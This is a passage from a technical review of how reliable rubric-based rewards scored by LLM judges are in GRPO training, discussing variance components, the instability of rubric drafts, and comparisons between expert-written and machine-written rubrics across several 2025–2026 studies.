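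- Judge noise, the variation between runs with the same answer and rubric, has a variance of 0.0004.

If each answer's reward is an average over $n_r$ rubrics, with $n_j$ judge runs for each rubric, the coefficient is:

$$E\rho^2=\frac{0.010}{0.010+\dfrac{0.006}{n_r}+\dfrac{0.0004}{n_r n_j}}$$

| Design | Judge runs per answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One rubric, judged once | 1 | 0.61 |
| One rubric, judged five times | 5 | 0.62 |
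| Four rubrics, each judged once | 4 | 0.86 |

Running the judge more times with the same rubric hardly improves reliability, because it reduces only the smallest source of error. With one rubric, reliability would not exceed 0.625 however many times the judge ran. Running the judge once with each of four rubrics gives much higher reliability than running it five times with one rubric, and it takes one fewer run.

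If all the variation is normally distributed, these values mean that one rubric would rank two randomly chosen answers in the right order about 79% of the time, and four rubrics about 88%. The "right order" is the order given by the average of all the generator's possible rubrics, which physicians may or may not agree with.

The coefficient also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. If the researcher tests reliability by running the judge repeatedly with one rubric, the interaction stays the same on every run and is counted as a real difference between answers. The coefficient is then 0.016/0.0164, or 0.98. Both 0.98 and 0.61 are correct for the same reward, but only 0.61 applies if the rubric is redrafted.

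Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, found a large gap of this kind in real scores. Two trained people and seven AI models graded 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 students. For emails, the reliability of a single AI rater was 0.651 when the researchers treated the writing task as fixed, but only 0.289 when they generalized to other tasks. The human raters' figure fell from 0.850 to 0.535. The AI raters included models as old as ChatGPT-3.5, so these levels may not apply to current judges. But the drop shows how much higher a coefficient can be when the researcher never varies a facet such as the writing task.

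### What survives within a GRPO group

GRPO ignores errors that shift every reward in a group equally, and the same reasoning can separate harmless rubric errors from harmful ones. The argument below is derived from the GRPO formula and is not a published finding. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) provides its starting point, which is about benchmarks. When two AI systems answer the same questions and face the same judges, anything that moves both scores equally cancels in the difference between them.

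Write the reward of answer $i$ as a sum:

$$r_i=\mu+a_i+b+d_i+e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward for the prompt, and $a_i$ is how far answer $i$ lies above or below that average across all possible rubrics. The term $b$ is the leniency of the rubric in use, $d_i$ is the additional credit or penalty that this rubric gives to answer $i$ in particular, and $e_i$ is judge noise. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward:

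$$r_i-\bar r=(a_i-\bar a)+(d_i-\bar d)+(e_i-\bar e)$$

Both $\mu$ and $b$ disappear, so uniform leniency has no effect. Because GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, halving all the differences would also leave the advantages unchanged. Leniency becomes harmful only when it pushes several answers up to the maximum reward, which erases the differences between them.

The term $d_i$ does not cancel. For example, removing the emergency item and the penalty from the warfarin rubric puts the dangerous Answer B ahead of Answer A. In a group of only these two answers, A's advantage would change from +1 to −1.

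For GRPO, the consistency version of the intraclass correlation is more relevant than the absolute-agreement version, as long as the same rubric and judge grade the whole group. The distinction matters in Song and colleagues' results for stories based on pictures. Their AI raters differed less in average strictness than the human raters did (a variance of 0.036 against 0.091), but agreed less about which students had written better, so their scores were less reliable. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.71 for AI raters and 0.81 for human raters.

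Training also repeats the rubric's errors more than the judge's, because a prompt usually keeps the same rubric throughout. If training returns to a prompt ten times and the policy writes similar answers each time, the judge noise differs on each visit, and its average has a variance of 0.00004. The rubric's error stays the same, so its variance remains 0.006. That is 150 times the variance of the judge noise, compared with 15 times on a single visit. If the developer generated a new rubric for each visit, errors that differed between drafts would average out too.

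The policy's answers change during training, so $d_i$ is not constant, but the rubric keeps giving the same credit for a particular feature, such as a list of warning signs. Rubrics for different prompts can also have opposite errors. If one gives too much credit for brevity and another for detail, their effects on the policy's general habits may partly cancel. Errors that a generator makes in most of its rubrics don't cancel, and neither does a judge's lasting preference for, say, confident wording. Although such a preference comes from the judge, it belongs in $d_i$ rather than in the judge noise.

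### How the set of answers changes the coefficient

Zhu (2026) showed in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that a reliability coefficient can reflect the answers more than the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them. For each missing statement, the answer had a 65% chance of containing a distractor, a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every criterion in advance.

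Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable. It got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, almost always by crediting an answer with a statement it didn't contain. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve it never mentioned. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones. The coefficient therefore can't be read as a measure of the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would have scored nearly the same.

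The near-exact match was partly a coincidence. If the judge had made the same number of errors at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. But its errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which made the criteria appear more consistent with one another. With usable answers to only 13 questions, Zhu could not rule out a true difference of about 0.07 in either direction. The main point doesn't depend on that estimate, because even an error-free judge gets a KR-20 of only 0.52 on these answers.

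Zhu also simulated answer sets while keeping the judge's error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer had the same 50% chance of meeting each criterion, and 0.68 when that chance varied between answers from 10% to 90%. A less accurate judge could even get a slightly higher KR-20 if the answers varied more. KR-20 was 0.451 with a 10% error rate and chances from 20% to 80%, and 0.457 with twice that error rate and the widest range of chances.

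A reliability coefficient measures how large the differences between answers are relative to the error in their scores, so it falls when the answers become more alike, even if the error stays the same. Testing specialists call this effect range restriction.

A policy's answers to a prompt often become more alike during training. In the earlier example, suppose the variance between answers falls from 0.010 to 0.002. If the other variances don't change, the coefficient for one rubric drops from 0.61 to 0.24, though neither the rubric nor the judge has got worse. The drop may be smaller in practice, because scores from different rubrics also disagree less when answers are similar. If the interaction variance also falls by four-fifths, the coefficient is still 0.56.

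A low coefficient may only mean that the answers differ little, so it is poor evidence against the judge. It can still correctly indicate a problem for training, because GRPO magnifies the remaining scoring error when the answers differ little. Developers should therefore measure reliability on the current policy's answers to the same prompt. A test set that mixes answers from strong and weak models contains larger differences, so it will make the reward look more reliable than it is in training.

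Zhu recommends reporting any reliability coefficient together with how widely the answers vary. If correct labels exist, researchers should also calculate the coefficient for the error-free verdicts and report how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects each criterion. In this experiment, the judge accepted 10.4% of missing statements and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which ones to rewrite.

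The judge's leniency narrows the gap between good and bad answers, because an answer that omits more statements has more chances to get undeserved credit. At the average error rate, the gap between an answer that meets two criteria and one that meets eight would shrink from 6 to about 5.4. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would largely undo this. The clustered errors are more worrying, because a policy gets little extra reward for meeting a criterion that the judge usually credits anyway.

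Zhu's answers repeated the checklist statements word for word, which makes them easier to judge than real answers. Zhu acknowledges that the error rate would therefore probably be higher with a realistic rubric.

### Item response theory and the 0.7 threshold

Item response theory, another approach from educational testing, is meant to separate a student's ability from the properties of the test. It estimates each student's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question distinguishes stronger students from weaker ones. Developers have built rewards on this theory.

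Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used it to test seven judges, all of them models from 2024 and 2025. The texts and images being judged took the place of the students. Four versions of the judge's instructions took the place of the questions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with some words replaced by synonyms. For a rating scale, the model is:

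$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})\big)}$$

This is the probability that text $j$ receives a score of at least $k$ under version $p$ of the instructions. Here $\theta_j$ is the text's underlying quality, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring $k$ or higher. A larger $\alpha_p$ means that scores change more sharply with quality.

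Choi and colleagues used the fitted model to calculate marginal reliability, which is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty in the estimates. They followed a common convention of treating values above 0.7 as acceptable, and read a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Zhu objects that this coefficient also depends on how much the texts differ, and Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. The seven judges' coefficients were between 0.34 and 0.53 when they decided whether replies in a conversation were understandable, but between 0.70 and 0.73 when they decided whether the replies drew on the facts provided. Both were yes/no questions. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even an excellent judge would have had few differences to detect. The coefficient also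 depends on the rating scale. GPT-4o's reliability for judging how natural the replies were rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one. A model that lacked the basic ability to judge is unlikely to have gained it from two more points on a scale.

Varying the instructions was still an advance, as Zhu acknowledges, because it shows how much the judge's scores depend on wording. Choi and colleagues measured that sensitivity separately from marginal reliability, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. When judging images, the models had marginal reliability from 0.80 to 0.96, so all of them would have passed the 0.7 threshold. But they were also the most sensitive to small changes in the instructions, and their scores had almost no correlation with people's.

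### Why more prompts don't remove disagreement between judges

When scores are noisy, researchers often respond by collecting more data. Anand shows why this doesn't work if judges disagree about which systems are better. In that study, nine judges used a 0–5 scale to rate answers from 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. As the number of test questions grows, the reliability of a single judge approaches a ceiling:

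$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance from judges favouring different systems. The formula does not include the number of questions. For MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges and 0.798 with the six current ones. Anand estimated that, even with those six, reaching a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 questions would require averaging over five judges.

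The earlier example had a similar ceiling of 0.625, because running the judge again could not remove the rubric's error. In training, prompts take the place of test questions. If a judge favours a certain style, it will do so on 1,000 prompts or 100,000, so a larger training set won't correct the bias.

Anand found that averaging two or three judges reduced the variance from their disagreements almost exactly in proportion to the number of judges. But the judges need to be different models, because using the same model through two providers added almost no independent judgment. Among five open-weight models, disagreement was 2.17 times as large between model families as within them.

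The judging format also changes the ceiling. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of rating each one, it rose to 0.986, although that test included only 11 systems. Pairwise judging introduced position bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

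The formula also applies to rubric rewards, but these values may not, because Anand's judges gave one overall rating instead of checking weighted criteria. Anand dropped a checklist version because, in a pilot with five systems and one judge, it separated the systems about a quarter as well as the overall rating did.

When Anand first measured judge noise, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies, because the service used to access the models had stored earlier responses and returned them. A developer who missed this would conclude that the judge was almost perfectly consistent.

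Even a real rise in reliability may do little for validity. When Anand went from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items on expert-rated news summaries, the reliability coefficient rose from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts, which is 1 for identical rankings, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving well before the largest panel.

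## Repeated-generation studies of rubric consistency

The example with several rubrics for one question used invented variances. Researchers can measure real variances by having a generator write several rubrics for the same prompt and grading the same answers with each. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) did this in the most detail in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. They used the rubrics to evaluate coding agents, not to train a model, but the rubrics are weighted lists of yes/no criteria, like most rubrics used in training.

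### Three rubrics for the same task

A coding agent is an AI system that repairs or extends software. Researchers usually run automated tests to assess its patch, the changes it makes to the code. Gerek and colleagues wanted a score for projects that lack usable tests. In their method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a description of the problem, explores the existing code and writes about ten criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 then reads the description, the patch and the criteria, but not the weights, and decides which criteria the patch meets. The score is the weighted share of criteria met.

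The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects. For 100 of them, Gerek and colleagues chose four patches: the official fix and the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring patches from AI systems. The judge graded each patch five times with the same rubric. The generator also wrote three separate rubrics for each task, and the judge graded the patches five times with each.

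| Measure | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.0200 | 0.0814 |
| Agreement on the order of the four patches (Kendall's tau) | 0.960 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

Regenerating the rubric changed scores about four times as much as repeating the judgment did, measured by standard deviation, so the variance was more than 16 times as large. But the standard deviation includes differences in overall leniency, which don't affect GRPO, so the figures on rank order are more informative.

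Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, two gradings with a tau of 0.96 order 2% of pairs differently, and two with a tau of 0.74 order 13% differently. The last row of the table understates the difference, because it counts 63 tasks with the same order across all five judge runs, but 33 to 37 tasks with the same order across only two rubrics.

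Gerek and colleagues also graded all 1,451 labelled patches that 15 AI systems had submitted for these 100 tasks. A patch's score changed by 0.11 on average between any two sets of rubrics, and tau was about 0.67, so the rubrics disagreed about the order of roughly one pair of patches in six. Across the whole benchmark, the systems solved between 25% and 79% of the tasks they attempted. In training, the answers in a group all come from one policy and usually differ less than these patches, so their order would probably depend even more on the rubric draft.

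A developer who checked only the rubrics' length and the balance of weight across categories would have missed this instability. The three sets averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria per rubric, and the share of weight on each of the four categories of criteria differed by at most 0.005.

A developer could average the scores from several drafts of a rubric, but each draft adds to the cost. The median cost of writing one of these rubrics was about $0.25, because the generator had to explore the code, while judging a patch cost about half a cent. Three extra drafts for each of 20,000 prompts would therefore cost about $15,000, not counting judging. Rubrics that require no exploration should be cheaper to write.

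### How stable averages hide unstable rewards

Gerek and colleagues also checked whether the rubrics gave higher scores to patches that passed the benchmark's tests. They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For one task, it is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. A perfect rubric gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

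Averaged over the 77 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, AUROC was 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 for the three sets of rubrics. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But the correlations between the sets' results on individual tasks were only 0.58 to 0.74. One draft of a task's rubric often separated good patches from bad ones better than another draft did, and which set did better varied from task to task.

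Two sets of rubrics can have the same average accuracy and still disagree on many prompts. For example, if each set ranks the better of two answers first on 84 of 100 prompts, but all their mistakes fall on different prompts, the sets disagree on 32 prompts. For each of those, the choice of set decides whether training reinforces the better or the worse answer. A benchmark doesn't show this disagreement because it reports only the average, but the disagreement affects the policy, which receives a separate reward for each prompt.

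The same problem affects the stability results that Xie and colleagues report for Auto-Rubric. They ran their whole method five times with different random seeds and different samples of preference data, producing five different rubric sets. They measured how often a judge using each set picked the better answer on four benchmarks. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.18 and 0.38 percentage points.

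The similar average accuracy of the five rubric sets shows that the method's average accuracy hardly depends on the sample of data, but the sets may still pick different answers. On the RewardBench2 benchmark, the larger of the two judges averaged 82% accuracy. Two rubric sets that are each wrong on 18% of items could disagree on between 0% and 36% of items. On the RewardBench benchmark, the same judge scored 92.98% without a rubric and 93.75% with one. Since removing the rubric changes the score by less than a point, it is unsurprising that replacing one rubric with another changes it very little.

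General rubrics like these are also easier to generate consistently than prompt-specific ones. A generator is likely to repeat broad headings such as factual accuracy and clarity, but it has many more ways to vary a list of facts that an answer about warfarin should contain.

### What the agent-safety study measured

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used rubrics written by GPT-5.1 to train AI agents to use software tools safely. To check the rubrics' consistency, they had GPT-5.1 write five rubrics for each of 200 tasks, then scored eight attempts at each task with all five. Programs check all but one type of criterion, so very little of the variation in scores can come from a judge.

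When GPT-5.1 wrote another rubric for the same task, the task's average score changed by 0.120 on a scale from −1 to 1. Loye and colleagues found a similar difference, 0.115, between scores from GPT-5.1's original rubrics and scores from versions that people had corrected.

The two numbers are comparable in scale, because they cover the same 200 tasks with the same weights for harmful, sensitive and harmless requests. But the human version began as a GPT-5.1 rubric, so 0.115 measures how much the reviewers changed. A rubric that people wrote from scratch could be much further from GPT-5.1's. This starting point also favours GPT-5.1 over the other generators that Loye and colleagues compared with the human version. Gemini-3-Pro's distance was 0.127 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's was 0.136, and a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is small compared with GPT-5.1's difference from itself.

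Averaging hid most of the variation here too. The overall averages of the five runs ranged from 0.088 to 0.121 and differed by at most 0.034, while scores for a single task typically differed by 0.120 across runs.

A more serious problem with using the figure of 0.120 to judge a training reward is that Loye and colleagues averaged the scores of the eight attempts at a task before comparing rubrics. GRPO subtracts this kind of average, and their training runs also used groups of eight. Suppose one rubric gives two attempts 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, so the measured difference is zero, but the two rubrics would train the policy in opposite directions. The study shows how much the rubrics vary in leniency, but not whether they rank attempts in the same order.

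### Comparing the text of the rubrics

Researchers can also compare the criteria directly, without grading anything. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that compares two images made from the same instruction. The model first writes a short rubric, usually with three or four weighted criteria, and then scores both images. Kan and colleagues had it write five rubrics for each instruction and measured how similar the criteria were in meaning.

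For image generation, the average similarity was 0.763 between rubrics for the same instruction and 0.563 between rubrics for different types of instruction. For image editing, the figures were 0.800 and 0.612. Because even rubrics for different types of instruction score well above zero, their similarity is the baseline for judging consistency. In both tasks, repeated rubrics for the same instruction were a little less than halfway from that baseline to a perfect match.

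The weights of matched criteria differed by 0.102 for generation and 0.110 for editing. Kan and colleagues call these differences small, but they are about a third or more of the average weight in a rubric with three or four criteria. The weights in a rubric add up to 1, so the average is 0.33 with three criteria and 0.25 with four.

Changing the generator changed the rubrics. Kan and colleagues asked three models from different companies to write rubrics for the same 400 image comparisons, and told each model which image people had preferred. The average overlap between two models' rubrics was 0.534, and in 8.5% of cases they had no criterion in common. Kan and colleagues argue that some variation is legitimate, since different valid criteria can support the same preference. They didn't test how often the different rubrics would lead to a different choice of image.

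Similar wording is weak evidence that two rubrics will give similar rewards. For example, all three criteria of the shortened warfarin rubric also appear in the full one, yet the two rubrics rank the answers in opposite orders.

Variation between drafts is also a reason to grade all the answers in a group with the same rubric, since a rubric's leniency cancels out only when it is used for every answer. When Kan and colleagues used GRPO to improve their model's scoring, they similarly kept the rubric fixed because attempts that used different criteria could not be compared fairly.

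### Rewording the rubric

A judge's verdicts can change even when a rubric's meaning stays the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this by reversing the numbers on a rubric's levels, so that the best answers received the lowest number, and then converting the scores back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never agreed with the originals better than an ordinary repeat run did, and every judge was affected to some degree. Rubrics made up of yes/no criteria avoid this problem because they have no levels to renumber.

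Reordering or rewording a rubric can also change scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared an original rubric with a reworded version and one that listed the criteria in reverse, using GPT-4o-mini, an older model, as the judge. Scores tended to change more under methods that used the rubric's raw text directly than under one that first turned the rubric into a fixed specification and later adjusted the distribution of scores. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics.

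Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, studied how edits to a rubric affected agreement between model judges and people on essay scoring and instruction following. Adding representative examples and context made the judges agree more with people and with themselves. More complex criteria and conservative ways of combining verdicts tended to reduce agreement with people. The judges also agreed more with people on tasks where people agreed more with one another, so low agreement between judges and people may partly reflect disagreement among people.

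If judges tend to disagree on unclear criteria, developers could use that disagreement to find them without human grading. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from three companies. They identified the parts of each rubric that caused the most disagreement and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. As a control, they made the same kind of edit to an equal number of other parts, chosen at random. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before collecting the results.

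On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, rewriting the disputed parts raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges by 0.069, from 0.577. The random edits had little effect, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed parts. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not improve. Their Kendall's tau with the experts' ratings changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so any improvement was probably very small. On HealthBench and on a set of conversations, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

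These results are compatible with those of Huynh and colleagues. When Han and Kim added examples to a rewritten criterion, they chose answers that the five judges had unanimously passed or unanimously failed. Such examples can help the judges apply their shared reading more consistently, but they contain no information about what experts think. Only 12 of the 23 rewritten parts had examples, and none were in HealthBench.

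In an exploratory analysis, Han and Kim found that the instructions around a criterion can also affect grading. HealthBench's official grading prompt matched physicians' verdicts less well than Han and Kim's own prompt, by 0.062 in macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives both verdicts equal weight. A developer who changes only the grading prompt can therefore get noticeably different rewards from the same rubric.

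*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a model could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. The paper treats this as a sign that ambiguity in the rubric affects the verdicts, but it does not establish a cause. Another explanation is that some criteria are easier to meet. Even a perfect judge would pass most answers on "replies in English" and fewer on "gives the correct dose", so the result is not evidence of error by itself.

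### Changing how the judge works

Researchers can measure a judge's consistency by repeating its judgments, but they need known correct verdicts to measure its accuracy. *RubricEval* (2026) provides 3,486 cases for testing how accurately judges apply individual criteria for following instructions. GPT-4o, a widely used judge, scored only 55.97% on the harder cases, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no verdicts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and judges score lower on hard cases than on ordinary ones. The score is therefore weak evidence of how accurate current models are, but it shows that a widely used judge can be inaccurate on difficult criteria.

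*RubricEval* found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time than when they assessed a whole checklist at once. Explicit reasoning also improved accuracy, and using both methods reduced the differences between judges.

Gerek and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to medium made its scores less consistent. The standard deviation of repeated scores rose from 0.020 to 0.030, and the judge used about ten times as many tokens. Average scores also changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. They kept reasoning off because the scores were more repeatable that way, but they had no correct verdicts to show which setting was more accurate. If reasoning improves accuracy here as it did in *RubricEval*, a developer who selects a judge for its consistency could end up with the less accurate one.

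### Errors that every draft shares

If a generator produced the same shortened warfarin rubric every time, with no mention of the emergency department, the standard deviation could be close to zero and Kendall's tau could be 1. Every draft would still lead to a higher score for the dangerous answer.

Repetition can still expose some omissions. If two of three drafts include the emergency department, comparing them shows that the third lacks it. Drafts from several models may expose more, since the low overlap that Kan and colleagues found suggests that models don't always omit the same things. But comparison can't expose a missing criterion if every draft omits it.

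Averaging scores across rubric drafts may not correct for criteria that should not be there. Gerek and colleagues told the generator to write criteria that any correct patch could meet, but correct patches that resembled the official fix averaged 0.872, while correct patches written differently averaged 0.777. They attribute this gap partly to criteria that describe where and how the official fix changed the code. The generator was not given the official fixes, although they may have been in its training data. They did not test whether this preference for patches resembling the official fix recurs in each new draft. If it does, averaging more drafts would make the scores more repeatable without removing it.

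Closely reading a rubric alone doesn't reveal what the generator left out either, as Gerek and colleagues point out. They recommend having experts list a task's requirements without seeing the generated rubric, so that researchers can check which ones are missing.

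## Comparisons with rubrics written by experts

In *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had people write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers and compared these rubrics with machine-written ones. Under the *Standards*, this comparison is mainly evidence based on content.

### One judge, three sources of criteria

Each pair contains two answers to the same instruction and a label showing which one people preferred. General chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, and the rest cover coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from existing datasets and kept only difficult ones. Some have instructions with several requirements, including unstated ones, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. In others, the worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.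 Others led judge models to make at least two kinds of reasoning error.

Two annotators wrote separate rubrics for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two, keeping only criteria that reflected a consensus. The finished rubrics usually have four to six yes/no criteria, because they list only essential conditions.

Each judge chose between the two answers in every pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The judge's other settings stayed the same. The table shows how often each judge chose the preferred answer.

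| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points when it wrote its own rubric, but the five judges that started above 50% gained only 1.6 to 4.4 points. The human-written rubric added another 22 to 28 points for every judge. Newer models have since replaced these judges, but the gap between self-written and human-written rubrics was not much smaller for Gemini-3-Pro than for the far weaker GPT-4o-mini.

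More computation didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Asking the models to refine their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the models just two criteria, picked at random from the human rubric, both did far better than with a full rubric of their own. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% and GPT-4o-mini reached 64.5%.

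Human graders also did worse with machine-written rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, they chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. As a judge, Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the rubrics rather than the judges' ability to apply them. Nobody graded the pairs without a rubric, so the test doesn't show whether the machine rubrics misled people or merely failed to help them.

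The judges still made mistakes with good rubrics. One noted that an answer failed the requirement for complete, ready-to-use code, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. A judge could not override its own verdicts like this under the weighted formula used in training. Accuracy with a rubric reward could therefore differ from these figures, even with the same criteria and judge.

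### Criteria that match and criteria that don't

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria directly, using rubrics from five generation methods. A language model decided whether each generated criterion was equivalent to a human-written one. Two criteria counted as equivalent only if they accepted and rejected essentially the same answers. On a sample of 200 generated criteria, people agreed with the model's decision 79% of the time.

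Rubric recall, the share of human criteria that the generated rubric contained, ranged from 26% to 54%. The best method, CheckEval, had some human help because it starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. The "hallucination rate", the share of generated criteria that matched no human one, ranged from 54% to 76%.

Calling unmatched criteria hallucinations is misleading, because they can still be sensible. An annotator who lists only essential conditions for the warfarin question might leave out the advice against aspirin, and a generated criterion that included it would then count as a hallucination. Longer generated rubrics also raise the hallucination rate. If a generated rubric has 15 distinct criteria and the human one has six, at least nine of the 15 can't match, so the rate is at least 60% even if the generated rubric includes every human criterion. Three of the five methods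 generated more than 13 criteria on average.

Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings of how necessary each criterion was to the instruction give a better estimate of how many were irrelevant. The model gave the lowest rating, meant for invented or irrelevant demands, to 17.9% of machine criteria and 10.1% of human ones. If these ratings are roughly right, most unmatched criteria were not invented. The low recall is more worrying, because missing criteria can reverse a ranking.

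### A rubric that rewards a false claim

One instruction in RubricBench asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and says the code should "handle all the cases". The annotators considered handling every case unrealistic. One answer provides a partial converter and claims it handles everything. The other explains that full coverage isn't feasible, then provides code for a defined subset.

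| Rubric | What it requires | Answer that claims full coverage | Answer that states its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Admits that full coverage is unrealistic, says what the code supports, and implements that part | Rejected as misleading | Accepted |
| Machine | Uses particular libraries and a particular code structure, and handles all cases | Accepted | Rejected as incomplete |

The user never asked for particular libraries, but the machine rubric's more serious fault is treating full coverage as a requirement that an answer can meet. A judge reading the code is unlikely to check every possible query, so the criterion rewards answers for claiming full coverage. Training on this rubric would make false claims of completeness more likely. Later studies use impossible requests like this one as adversarial tests.

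### How the choice of pairs affects the gap

Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored below chance. This is possible because the filter preferentially kept pairs in which the worse answer looks better, so a judge that favours long, polished answers will often choose wrongly. Part of DeepSeek-v3.2's 19-point gain from its own rubric therefore came from reducing a bias that the filter had exposed.

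The gap must be much smaller on easier pairs. On RewardBench, the larger judge that Xie and colleagues tested reached 93.75% with a machine-written rubric, so a human rubric could have added at most 6.25 points. The RubricBench figures show how much rubric quality can matter when superficial cues are misleading, but not how common such cases are.

Safety pairs also contribute disproportionately to the gap between machine-written and human rubrics. They make up 7% of the benchmark but account for about 4.6 points of Gemini-3-Flash's 27-point gap. On these pairs, the judge chose correctly 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% with the human ones. Its rubrics tended to list what a harmful request demanded without requiring a refusal. A developer might recover much of those 4.6 points by adding one fixed safety criterion to every rubric.

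Even so, difficult pairs may be a reasonable test for a training reward. A policy that learns to raise its score from the judge may write longer, more polished and more confident answers, and the filter favored pairs in which the worse answer had these features. The pairs could therefore resemble a policy's answers late in training more closely than a random sample would.

### Training a generator away from expert criteria

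In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) used the human rubrics from RubricBench to test a newer rubric generator. Earlier methods such as *OpenRubrics* learn criteria by contrasting a better answer with a worse one, which can leave out a requirement that both answers meet or both miss. Liu and Wang instead had a large model derive rubrics by reasoning about the instruction alone. They kept a rubric only if the scores it produced agreed with the preference label, then trained a small model to imitate the kept rubrics.

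They compared this generator with two larger ones trained on contrasts. Precision here is the share of generated criteria that match a human-written one, or 100% minus the "hallucination rate".

| Generator | Recall, chat | Precision, chat | Recall, instruction following | Precision, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B, trained on contrasts | 28.9% | 20.3% | 43.8% | 26.4% |
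| Rubric-ARM-8B, trained on contrasts | 25.3% | 24.2% | 41.0% | 31.9% |
| New generator, after imitation | 31.1% | 37.5% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| New generator, after reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 29.3% | 39.2% | 39.0% |

Reasoning from the instruction mainly improved precision. The generator wrote fewer criteria that weren't in the experts' rubrics, but it still missed more than half of the experts' criteria.

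The last row gives the results after Liu and Wang trained the new generator further with GRPO. A rubric received a reward of 1 if a fixed judge using it scored the preferred answer strictly higher, and 0 otherwise. The match with expert criteria worsened on every measure. F1, which combines recall and precision, fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat and from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction following. Yet the judge's accuracy on the same prompts hardly changed, from 52.7% to 52.3% on chat and from 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction following.

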